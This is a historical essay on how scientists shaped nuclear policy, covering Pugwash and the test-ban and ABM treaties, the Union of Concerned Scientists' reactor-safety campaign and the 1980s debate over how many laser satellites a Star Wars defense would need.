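Scientists broadly agreed that heavy fallout could kill, but disagreed about the harm from the small doses that reached everyone else. In 1956 a National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded that even a little radiation causes some harmful mutations, in proportion to the dose. It was less certain whether cancer followed the same rule. Edward Teller, by then a leading advocate of testing, argued that the danger from fallout was very small and might not exist. He debated Pauling on television in February 1958.

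Part of the quarrel was about how to express the same risk. Suppose fallout gave each person an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying of cancer. For an individual, that is negligible beside the ordinary risks of life, as defenders of testing often pointed out. In a world of 3 billion people, it means 30,000 deaths. The rest of the quarrel was about the evidence for a threshold dose below which radiation does no harm. If there is such a threshold and fallout doses lie below it, fallout causes no deaths.

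Pauling's largest estimates depended on carbon-14, which the explosions also produced. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) recalls that Pauling and Andrei Sakharov, then a Soviet bomb designer, each estimated that carbon-14 would cause millions of genetic defects and cancers. About 80% of strontium-90 decays within 70 years, but less than 1% of carbon-14 does, so nearly all the victims would belong to later generations. The estimates therefore assumed that tiny doses do proportionate harm and that harm thousands of years away counts fully.

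Regulators later adopted the first assumption as a precaution, but the effects of very small doses are still too slight to measure directly. Pauling's position was scientifically defensible, but both he and the officials who assured the public that fallout was harmless claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. British Pugwash (2025) lists it among the treaties for which the conferences have been "widely credited with laying the foundations". Justifying that credit would require tracing an idea from a meeting to an official and from the official to a decision.

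The first part of that path is fairly clear. Nine of the first eleven conferences discussed a test ban, and much of the discussion was about the inspections needed to enforce it. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, attended the second conference in Quebec in the spring of 1958. He reported to the committee and the president that a ban would not endanger American security. After the Moscow conference of 1960, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban, and he soon became Kennedy's science adviser. A Kennedy official later called him "a driving force" behind the test ban negotiations. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me" in that effort.

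Rubinson, who collected this evidence, concludes that Pugwash scientists played an active part in bringing about the treaty. The evidence shows that Wiesner attended, reported and pressed for a ban, but not that anything he learned at a meeting changed Kennedy's or Khrushchev's mind, and the most favourable testimony dates from decades later. Other advisers were less impressed. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, heard what he called a "hard sell" from Rabinowitch in 1960 and replied that he was not at all sure of the conferences' value.

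The timing also suggests other causes. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that the Soviet government offered on March 31, 1958, to halt its tests if the United States and Britain did the same. The Quebec conference was only just opening, so it cannot have prompted the offer. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes the 1963 treaty as "hastily arranged" after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Cousins, the founder of SANE, also carried messages between the two leaders in the months before the agreement, so Pugwash was not even the only unofficial channel.

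The terms of the treaty weaken Pugwash's claim further. The Americans wanted at least eight inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground tests, and the Soviets would not allow so many. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving underground tests legal, which set aside the question on which Pugwash had spent much of its effort. The treaty banned the tests that caused most of the fallout, which the public had been complaining about. Von Hippel calls it an environmental treaty more than an arms control treaty.

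Without Pugwash, Wiesner would have known less about Soviet thinking, but he would probably still have advised Kennedy and favored a test ban. Both governments would have had the same reasons to want one after the Cuban missile crisis, so a similar treaty seems likely. The conferences may have made ratification a little harder. In the 1963 Senate hearings, conservatives claimed that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow while their government was planning new tests, which it carried out in 1961. The Senate still approved the treaty, 80 to 19.

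### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger for the 1972 treaty, which limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. American scientists had argued that such defenses would make both countries less safe. If one side built defenses, the other could build more warheads to overwhelm them. Defenses might also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. If one country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can intercept 300, then 700 get through in a full attack. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 700, it can intercept the remaining 300 and escape retaliation.

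Two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented the case against missile defense at a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply skeptical. By the end of the year he was more sympathetic, according to two Americans who had met him before and after. Much of the persuading seems to have happened in informal meetings between conferences. One regular forum was the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, which grew out of talks after the Moscow conference. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences chaired the group.

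Researchers have found very little direct evidence of what the Soviet scientists then told their leaders, although Soviet officials attended a study group meeting in December 1967 and several of the scientists had connections at the top of the government. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who worked in the Academy, party and Foreign Ministry archives in Moscow, singles out a report by Millionshchikov as especially valuable (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*). But Millionshchikov wrote it in September 1972, four months after the treaty, to justify further government support for Pugwash, so he had a strong reason to claim credit.

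Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials, who put it directly to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in June 1967. He rejected it. His government changed its position over the next few years, but it also wanted an agreement with Washington and had run into trouble with its own defenses. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), President Nixon's administration also had mixed motives, seeking disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time.

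Whether Soviet leaders would have accepted a limit on missile defense without Pugwash depends on what they thought of the technology. If they had already decided it would not work, they gave up little by accepting a limit and would probably have done so anyway. If they still had hopes for it, they needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists had supplied a good one. Historians have not found the documents that would settle this. It is easier to credit the meetings with changing the Soviet scientists' own minds. They could have read the American arguments in journals, but those were written for Americans, and a skeptical Soviet reader could not question the author.

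### Historians' doubts and Evangelista's reply

Kraft and colleagues point out that many of the relevant records are still classified and that informal diplomacy leaves few traces. When an interviewer in 1995 asked Ruth Adams, who took part in Pugwash from the beginning, for examples of single encounters that changed a policy, she said this was the wrong way to put the question (Adams, in *Reflections 1957-2003*). She may have been right, but gradual influence over decades is much harder to test.

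The historian John Krige, writing in the same review forum as Evangelista, questions whether the Western delegates were independent. He argues that nobody had to coach Wiesner, who could be relied on to present the views current in official Washington. On this account, Pugwash was useful as a channel between two establishments, and its usefulness owed little to the independence of science. Krige also complains that historians have not properly examined how Pugwash's emphasis on fallout affected the test ban.

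Evangelista accepts that some American delegates stayed close to the White House, partly to raise their standing with foreign colleagues. But he notes that the State Department sometimes tried to restrain them. In the early 1960s it forbade members of an official arms control advisory board to pursue separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Officials would have had less need to do this if the scientists had only repeated government policy. He also stresses that Soviet participants did not at first accept the reasoning behind mutual deterrence, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. This is good evidence that delegates did more than repeat their governments' positions, but it does not show that the Soviet government would have refused the treaty without them.

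### Public pressure and private access

Von Hippel, who co-wrote *Advice and Dissent*, offered another explanation at a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima in November 2025. He argued that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. Fallout engaged the public before 1963. Missile defense became a public issue when the US Army decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. Residents did not want warheads nearby, whatever they thought of nuclear strategy. In von Hippel's account, Congress started listening only then to the scientists who had been saying that an enemy could easily defeat the system. Congress turned against the system, and Nixon had to trade it away for limits on the Soviet system.

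Von Hippel's argument fits the American side of both treaties well, but he chose cases that ended in agreement. The public had also taken a keen interest in international control of the bomb in 1946, and those talks failed. His argument fits the Soviet side less well because the government did not answer to voters, and people in Moscow who objected to the interceptors around their city had no equivalent of Congress to complain to. Sakharov pleaded with Khrushchev for fewer high-yield tests without success, despite his standing as a weapons designer. For the Soviet side of the 1972 treaty, von Hippel himself credits the study group, where American scientists convinced Soviet scientists, who then convinced their leaders.

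## The Union of Concerned Scientists and the fight over reactor safety, from 1969

Some of the American scientists who opposed missile defense in the late 1960s organized at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In December 1968, two graduate students showed Kurt Gottfried, a physicist visiting from Cornell, a proclamation that opposed American foreign and defense policy and called for a research strike. Gottfried rewrote it in terms that senior professors might accept, according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*. Fifty signed it, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), as the text is now titled, asked colleagues to stop research on March 4, 1969, and spend the day discussing the misuse of science. It opposed antiballistic missiles and a larger nuclear arsenal, and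 proposed turning research toward environmental and social problems.

The union's founders claimed special knowledge as scientists while openly taking a political side. In *Founding Document*, a statement for the participants on March 4, Gottfried (1969) argued that scientists had a duty to inform the public and guide policy, and that they could do so only by entering politics. He also argued that only scientists could properly evaluate advanced weapons or estimate what industry would do to the global environment.

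Several hundred people signed on to the union in 1969, but by early 1972 only two were doing its work. One was Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for experiments that revealed quarks. He had advised the Defense Department as a member of JASON, a group of academic scientists, but Bjorken, Friedman and colleagues (2009) write in *Henry Way Kendall* that by 1969 he thought he might achieve more from outside. The other was Daniel Ford, a young Harvard economist who had come across troubling information about reactors while studying the costs of pollution. Ford had joined a challenge to the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, and in the spring of 1971 he asked Kendall and another MIT physicist, James MacKenzie, for technical help.

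Kendall told Aaserud in the interview *Henry Kendall* (1986) that the weapons issue had not revived the union because many groups were already making the case against the arms race and it had nothing new to add. Reactor safety did, he said, because the union had information that hardly anyone outside the government and industry had seen.

### How a reactor loses its coolant

Ordinary water cools the core of nearly all American power reactors. The core holds uranium fuel in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the high-pressure water flashes into steam and rushes out. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. This decay heat starts at 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power and falls below 2% in about an hour. In a reactor that produces 3,300 megawatts of heat, 7% is 231 megawatts.

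The emergency core cooling system must pump in water fast enough to refill the reactor vessel and cover the fuel. Any delay makes this harder. The hot fuel tubes swell and can narrow the channels between them. Their zirconium reacts with steam, which releases more heat and leaves the metal brittle. When cool water arrives, the brittle tubes may shatter, and water cannot flow properly through the fragments. The fuel may then melt through the steel vessel and the concrete floor of the containment building.

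Engineers expected the containment buildings of small early reactors to hold even if the core melted. They lost that confidence as manufacturers built larger reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, set up a task force, which acknowledged in 1967 that a loss of coolant could breach containment if the emergency cooling failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over licensing, describes this in its history as a turning point, because public safety now depended heavily on a cooling system that had little experimental support.

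Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes the first tests, four experiments at the commission's Idaho test site in November and December 1970. Researchers heated a model core electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests did not show that a real system would fail, because the model core was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the apparatus had one cooling loop where a real plant had two to four. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on engineers' methods for predicting how a real system would behave.

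A larger physical model would only partly remove the doubt. If engineers shrink every length tenfold, the area of metal falls by a factor of 100 and the volume of water by a factor of 1,000, so each liter of water touches ten times as much hot metal. They can correct one ratio only by distorting others. The commission was building a 55-megawatt test reactor called LOFT, but it had delayed the project for years, partly by moving money to a different type of reactor. Engineers had to rely on computer models in place of full-scale tests and had too few good tests to check the models.

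Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory raised a separate worry. Manufacturers said the cladding would survive up to 2,700°F, but the researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

The commission tried to keep the Idaho results quiet and at first withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. On June 19 the commission issued interim rules that limited the cladding temperature in an accident to 2,300°F. The union published its first reactor report in July, called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless", and demanded a halt to new operating licenses. The commission decided to hold public hearings, which it hoped would settle the question for all plants at once.

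### The core cooling hearings, 1972 and 1973

The hearings opened in January 1972 before a board of commission employees. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the commission's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The union handled the coalition's technical work. Few citizens' groups could have questioned an engineer about heat transfer, so they needed scientists to make their case credible. In return, the union, which had almost no members left, gained a national constituency.

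Neither Kendall nor Ford was a reactor engineer, and the industry could call on dozens, so they cross-examined the other side's specialists about their own doubts. Philip Rittenhouse, who studied cladding at Oak Ridge, did not think the interim rules were cautious enough, and under questioning he named about thirty other people in the commission and its laboratories who agreed. William Cottrell, who ran Oak Ridge's nuclear safety program, had written to the commission before the hearings that his group was not certain the rules were adequate. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned their superiors that nobody could predict how well emergency cooling would work with enough confidence to license plants on that basis.

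This testimony probably did more damage than anything Kendall or Ford could have said. A listener might suspect the union of opposing reactors whatever the evidence, but the laboratory scientists worked in the nuclear program and had good reasons to stay silent. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, they shared some of the union's reservations but not its "alarmist language".

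Kendall told Aaserud that he had assumed officials and manufacturers were unaware of the problems, but the hearings convinced him that they had known and had pressed researchers to keep quiet. Kendall was not an impartial witness, but Walker, a historian employed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, documents the secrecy over the Idaho tests. Officials expected to resolve the technical questions quickly and feared that publicity would delay licenses in the meantime, so their secrecy does not show that they thought the reactors were dangerous.

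The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. In December 1973 the commission lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and capped oxidation at 17% of the cladding's thickness. Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, trace both limits mainly to tests at Oak Ridge, where D. O. Hobson heated tubes in steam, quenched them in water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings. Six samples heated to 2,400°F for only two minutes broke without bending, even though oxidation had left most of their thickness apparently sound. At that temperature the remaining metal had absorbed enough oxygen to become brittle. A limit on oxidation alone would not have prevented this, so the commission also needed a limit on temperature.

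The union had won a stricter rule but not a halt to licensing. Two independent groups then examined the evidence. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology reviewed the hearing record, including fifteen technical quantities that the commission's advisers doubted had been calculated cautiously enough. They concluded that the speed at which water would rise through the core was especially important, and recommended a minimum rate, larger tests and design improvements. They agreed with the union that the evidence was incomplete, but treated the gaps as problems that engineers could solve.

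The American Physical Society assembled a dozen physicists, chemists and engineers under Harold Lewis of the University of California. In their summary, printed in *Nuclear reactor safety* in the July 1975 issue of Physics Today, they reported no grounds for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents. They had no reason to doubt that emergency cooling would work in most circumstances. But they found no thorough quantitative basis for judging its performance, and they could not be sure that the official calculations erred on the side of caution in every case. They did not expect LOFT to settle the matter, because it could not reproduce all the conditions of a full-sized reactor.

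The union was right that the commission had claimed more than it could demonstrate, but was probably too pessimistic about the cooling systems. In LOFT's first large-break test with a nuclear core, in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted. Hache and Chung report that later experiments also supported the 1973 limits for new fuel.

Both sides had missed that cladding can absorb hydrogen, which may make it brittle even when oxidation is well below 17%. After more research on how cladding becomes brittle, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed new limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. The subject is current again because American utilities want to keep fuel in their reactors for longer. Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026) warn in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis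 Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation* that many tests of such fuel used a heating rate that was inherited from early experiments and does not represent a real accident.

The hearings also hurt the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished in 1974 and replaced with separate agencies for promotion and regulation. Kendall gave the safety scandal much of the credit for this. There were other causes too. Critics had objected to the commission's double role for years, and after the Arab oil embargo President Nixon wanted a new agency that would license reactors faster.

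### The Rasmussen study and its critics

Even a perfect rule for emergency cooling would have left the public not knowing how likely a disaster was. Government scientists had estimated in a 1957 study, WASH-740, that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, but they could only guess at its probability. An unpublished 1965 update raised the possible toll to about 45,000. In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to produce a better estimate. Wellock (2021) finds in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that some officials wanted a sound tool for regulation, while others hoped mainly to reassure the public and "bury" the earlier figures.

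Rasmussen's study, known as WASH-1400, combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. Analysts estimate how often each part fails, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the paths that end in a melted core.

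Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If emergency cooling fails when both of its pumps fail, and each pump fails once in 100 attempts, independent failures would disable both once in 10,000 attempts. But if a fire or power fault also disables both pumps together once in 1,000 attempts, the system will fail about eleven times as often. In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

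Wellock collects several estimates that show how little agreement there was before Rasmussen:

| Estimate | Chance of a major accident in one year of a reactor's operation |
|---|---|
| Experts polled for WASH-740, 1957 | About 1 in 1 million |
| Planning Research Corporation, for the 1965 update | No more than 1 in 500 |
| A second estimate for the 1965 update | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion |
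| Rasmussen's rough estimate, May 1973 | About 1 in 1 million |
| Rasmussen's draft study, August 1974 | 1 in 17,000 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some refer only to disasters and the last covers any melted core. Still, Rasmussen had found that a core was much more likely to melt than most experts had assumed. With 1,000 reactors, a core would melt about once every 17 years. He also concluded that most such accidents would do little harm to the public, and the study's executive summary emphasized this by comparing nuclear risks with those of air crashes, dam failures and earthquakes.

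In November 1974 the union and the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, charged that the risk of an accident in the early 1980s would be over 400 times greater than Rasmussen had stated. Gruss, in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, says that Kendall and Sidney Moglewer, an analyst at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, wrote the critique. MacKenzie, then the union's chairman, said that the same methods had failed to predict accidents in the aerospace industry. David Inglis, a physicist who had worked on the critique, questioned the motives of Rasmussen's team, much as others questioned the union's, saying that it consisted of people "whose bread and butter comes from the nuclear enterprise".

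Risk combines the chance of an accident with the harm it does, and the union's figure looks very different for each. If the factor of 400 applied to the chance alone, a core would melt about once in every 43 reactor-years. American power plants have since run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, in which one core has melted. The union's rate would imply more than 100, and Rasmussen's about 0.3. Safety improvements can explain some of the difference, but the union's figure would still be far too high.

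The union had a better case on the harm an accident would cause. The American Physical Society group did not check Rasmussen's probabilities, but it recalculated the long-term effects of one accident from his draft study. According to *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975), in the Federation of American Scientists' Public Interest Report, the group expected between 3,000 and 20,000 genetic defects, where the draft had given 310.

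The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked Lewis to lead a review of WASH-1400. His group reported in 1978 that fault trees and event trees were sound methods that regulators should use more widely, but that the study had weak data and poor statistics. The group could not tell whether the estimated chance of a melted core was too high or too low, but it was sure that Rasmussen had greatly understated the uncertainty. It considered the executive summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

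The union had complained in 1974 that officials left out the doubts whenever they summarized the study, and the Lewis review confirmed this. MacKenzie's objection to the method itself has held up less well, since regulators in many countries now use that method.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radioactive material got out.

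The accident gave some support to both the union and its opponents. Critics had long argued that no plant so complex could be foolproof, and Bjorken and colleagues write that Kendall's testimony at the hearings had anticipated some of the problems. But emergency cooling, the system he had doubted most, worked once the operators let it run, and Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as leading causes of a core meltdown.

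The hearings may even have directed attention to the wrong accident. In an account of its research from the mid-1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes its concentration on loss-of-coolant accidents largely to the hearings, although such accidents were only one of some 47 kinds of event that its safety analyses considered. Regulators also assumed that the most likely cause was a break in a large pipe. Two years of argument about large breaks probably reinforced that assumption, though the union did not invent it.

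### The rival petitions of 1975

By the mid-1970s scientists were also campaigning for nuclear power. In January 1975 Hans Bethe released a statement by more than thirty prominent scientists, about a third of them Nobel laureates, who saw no reasonable alternative to using more nuclear power. On August 6, the thirtieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the union sent the White House and Congress a petition from about 2,300 scientists. The signers wanted a drastic cut in reactor construction until the government had dealt with the problems of safety, waste and the security of nuclear materials.

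Bethe's statement was an early example of an organized response to scientific critics of nuclear power. His list had more famous names and the union's was much longer, but neither could settle the dispute, because much of it concerned how much energy the country needed after the oil embargo and how much risk it should accept to get it. Physicists had no special authority on either question. The two sides were not fixed political camps. Bethe helped oversee the American Physical Society study, which criticized the government's safety research, and he later worked with Kendall against missile defense.

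### Safety reform and abolition

Some of the union's allies in the safety debate wanted better reactors, while others wanted no reactors at all. The Clamshell Alliance occupied the construction site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in 1977 to stop the plant from being built, rather than to win stricter safety rules such as a lower limit on cladding temperatures.

The ecologist Paul Ehrlich argued for abolishing nuclear power in the same issue of the FAS Public Interest Report. He would oppose it even if engineers removed every direct hazard, because cheap and abundant energy would let people destroy the ecological systems on which they depend. The performance of emergency cooling therefore could not settle the question for someone with his views. The editors pointed out that his argument also applied to cheap solar power.

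Supporters of nuclear power could therefore suspect that the safety argument was a pretext for making reactors too slow and expensive to build. Each new requirement did add delay and cost, which suited abolitionists whether or not it prevented accidents. But the charge assumes that the union did not believe its own claims. There is no good evidence that Kendall and Ford disbelieved what they said in the early 1970s, and the testimony from Oak Ridge shows that informed people inside the nuclear program had similar concerns.

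The union's later statements strengthened the charge. In 1986 Kendall told Aaserud that nuclear power was a technology that had failed. After the Chernobyl disaster that year, a representative of the union said that "nuclear power is inherently dangerous", which implied that reform could do little to make it safe. The accident was weak evidence about American reactors, which differed in design from Chernobyl's and had containment buildings.

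The union tried to keep its allies from damaging its reputation. Kendall told Aaserud that it seldom worked with other environmental groups in the 1970s, because many knew too little about the subject and would not give up weak arguments. He believed that one serious technical mistake could ruin a critic, while the government could survive many. He made an exception for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The union spent six months persuading Nader that its technical case was sound, and he joined it at a press conference in January 1973. By then Kendall had given up on convincing the commission or Congress directly and wanted as much public pressure as possible.

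Public support also changed the union. It incorporated in the mid-1970s and began raising money by mail, and its membership jumped after Three Mile Island. By 1986 it had about 100,000 supporters, a budget of about $3.5 million and offices in Cambridge and Washington. Only 15 to 20% of the supporters were scientists, and a board, not the membership, set policy. Critics called the name misleading. According to EBSCO, Kendall replied that the union had always been clear about who its supporters were and circulated its statements among scientists for endorsement. His reply was fair for statements that thousands of scientists had signed, but less convincing for everything else the union published under its name.

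### Existing and new reactors, to 2026

From the 1970s on, the union hired people with more direct experience of reactors. Robert Pollard, an engineer who resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1976 over safety, joined its staff. Two decades later, so did David Lochbaum, who had worked in the industry. They concentrated on faults at particular plants. EBSCO credits the union's investigations with leading to the closure of Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts in 1992 and Trojan in Oregon in 1993, although the owners of both also faced expensive repairs.

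Climate change made it harder to treat closing a reactor as a simple gain, because utilities often replaced its output by burning gas. In its 2018 report *The Nuclear Power Dilemma*, the union supported temporary financial help for plants that were losing money, if they met strict safety standards and the states also invested in renewable energy and efficiency. The report is better evidence of the union's sincerity than any of its warnings, because an organization that used safety only as a pretext would have had little reason to help reactors stay open.

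The union has been less welcoming to new designs. In *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021), its physicist Edwin Lyman argued that most proposed reactors not cooled by ordinary water were unlikely to be much safer than existing ones, and that some could make it easier to obtain material for weapons. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors faster and reconsider its radiation standards. Lyman warned that a weaker regulator would make a serious accident more likely, and that the nuclear industry would fail if it neglected safety.

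## The missile defense dispute and the founding of the George C. Marshall Institute, 1983 to 1989

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He wanted them to find a way to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, so that the country would no longer depend on the threat of retaliation. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars" because many of its weapons would be in orbit. At the time of the speech, a large popular movement was campaigning for a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Reagan's proposal reopened a dispute over missile defense that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had mostly settled in 1972.

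The Union of Concerned Scientists made the technical case against the program. Its panel included Henry Kendall as well as Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, the two physicists who had written against missile defense in 1968. Bethe had won a Nobel Prize, and Garwin had worked on the hydrogen bomb and served on the Pentagon's Defense Science Board. The union had no reactor engineer when it entered the reactor hearings, but several members of this panel had worked on weapons for decades.

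### The case against a shield

A long-range missile of the 1980s typically fired its rockets for three to five minutes, a period called the boost phase. A carrier called a bus then released as many as ten warheads, one at a time, toward different targets. The warheads coasted through space and came down about half an hour after launch. SDI's planners hoped to attack the missiles and warheads at every stage. If each of three layers of defense stopped 80% of what reached it, 0.8% would get through, or about 80 of the 10,000 warheads the Soviet Union could send.

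That sum is valid only if failure in one layer does not cause failure in the next, an assumption that had also caused problems in the reactor risk studies. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, argued that the later layers would collapse if the first let many missiles past. Each bus could release 100 empty balloons weighing 100 grams apiece and hide its warheads in identical ones. With no air to slow the lighter balloons, they would all travel together, and the defense would face hundreds of thousands of objects that looked alike. Supporters replied that an empty balloon would recoil more than a loaded one if a laser tapped it, but the satellites would have to tap every object in the cloud within about twenty minutes. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, told Congress that "proliferation and decoys, decoys, decoys, decoys" could overcome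 any defense.

The defense therefore had to destroy most of the missiles during the boost phase. Only weapons in space could do so, because the curve of the Earth hides Soviet missile fields from American soil. A satellite in low orbit passes close to a given missile field only about twice a day, so many of the satellites would be out of range when an attack began. Bethe and colleagues called this the "absentee" problem. A satellite 36,000 kilometers above the equator would stay above the same spot, but it would need a mirror 100 meters across to aim accurately at a booster.

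The Soviet Union could also make the job harder at modest cost. It could add real missiles, or fake ones without warheads, and the defense would have to shoot at both. It could attack the satellites, which would be far more fragile than the missiles. Or it could build missiles that burned out sooner. According to a study for the government's own review panel, headed by James Fletcher, a missile could finish its boost and release its warheads in 60 seconds while giving up no more than 20% of its payload.

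Reagan's advisers said that experts had found the goal realistic, but the Fletcher panel was less confident. Its deputy chairman, General John Toomay, said its assessment and its recommendation differed like "the horse you bet on and the sentimental favorite".

### How many laser satellites?

The union's worst mistake was about the number of laser stations needed. In March 1984, in a report excerpted by The New York Review of Books, its panel concluded that stations in low orbit would "have to number in the thousands" even if the Soviet Union did nothing in response. The panel's exact figure was 2,400, and it estimated that launching them alone would cost more than $70 billion.

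Robert Jastrow, a physicist who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, attacked that figure in *Commentary* magazine in December 1984. He had tested it by turning a sheet of celluloid over a map of the northern hemisphere to imitate the Earth's rotation. He found that 200 satellites would be enough, and friends in the weapons laboratories told him the right answer was about 100. His article and the letters answering it are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025), a folder of White House papers.

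All the estimates below are for an attack by the 1,400 land-based missiles the Soviet Union then had. They assume lasers of 20 or 25 megawatts, at least ten times as powerful as the one the Pentagon planned to demonstrate by 1987.

| Estimate | Satellites | Main change or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Union's report, March 1984 | 2,400 | All the missiles in one place |
| Union's Senate testimony, April 1984 | 800 | Missiles spread across the Soviet Union |
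| Union's book and article, autumn 1984 | 300 | Satellites closer to their targets destroy them faster |
| Garwin's paper, December 1984 | 162 | Fuller calculation |
| Livermore laboratory, cited by Jastrow | 90 | Missiles half as resistant to heat as the Fletcher panel assumed |

The estimate fell from 2,400 satellites to 300 because of two oversights by the panel. It had placed every Soviet missile at a single point, although the real ones lay along an arc of about 5,000 miles, where more of the satellites could reach some of them. It had also ignored that a laser beam spreads with distance, so a nearby satellite can burn through a missile's skin sooner than a distant one. Carter (1984) had already estimated about 160 satellites in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a study for Congress.

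Much of the remaining gap came from guesses about machines that nobody had built, such as how long a laser would need to turn from one missile to the next. A laser that had 100 seconds and needed one second to destroy each missile could destroy 25 missiles if it took three seconds to turn, as Garwin assumed in one calculation. If it took a tenth of a second, which was the program's goal, it could destroy about 90.

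### The cost of adding missiles

The initial size of the satellite fleet mattered less than how fast it would have to grow if the Soviet Union built more missiles. Jastrow relied on a rule from the Los Alamos laboratory that the fleet would have to grow only with the square root of the number of missiles. Suppose *N* satellites face *M* missiles spread over a wide area, so that each satellite has *M*/*N* missiles to destroy. A larger fleet also brings each satellite closer to its targets, and because a beam weakens with the square of the distance, the time needed for each missile falls in proportion to 1/*N*. The time each satellite needs for its share is then proportional to *M*/*N*², so destroying four times as many missiles in the same time requires only twice as many satellites.

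The rule fails if the new missiles are all in one place, because adding satellites then does not bring the average satellite in range any closer to the missiles. In that case, four times as many missiles require four times as many satellites. Carter objected that the rule was unrealistic even for scattered missiles, since satellites orbit well above their targets. Livermore's figures for the existing missile fields were still close to the rule, with 60 satellites rising to 90 when the number of missiles doubled, but the Soviet Union could choose to put new missiles in one place.

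Bethe, Garwin and four colleagues answered Jastrow in *Commentary* with an example that suited their case. They assumed 3,000 small new missiles in one cluster, burning so fast that the lasers had only 40 seconds to fire. Livermore had calculated that 120 satellites could stop 1,400 clustered missiles in 150 seconds, so stopping the new force would require 120 × (3,000 ÷ 1,400) × (150 ÷ 40), or 964 satellites. Jastrow dropped the clustering and the fast burn and got 88. The other two figures in this table follow from the same arithmetic and his estimate that spreading the missiles out would cut the number of satellites needed by a factor of three.

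| Satellites against 3,000 new missiles | Slow-burning | Fast-burning |
|---|---|---|
| All in one cluster | about 260 | 964 |
| Spread across the Soviet Union | 88 | about 320 |

The two sides also disagreed about costs. The critics estimated that the satellites would cost about $1 trillion, 20 times their estimate of $50 billion for the new missiles. Jastrow estimated that the satellites would cost about $100 billion, between a tenth and a quarter of his estimate for the missiles, which was $400 billion to $1 trillion, based on the large American MX.

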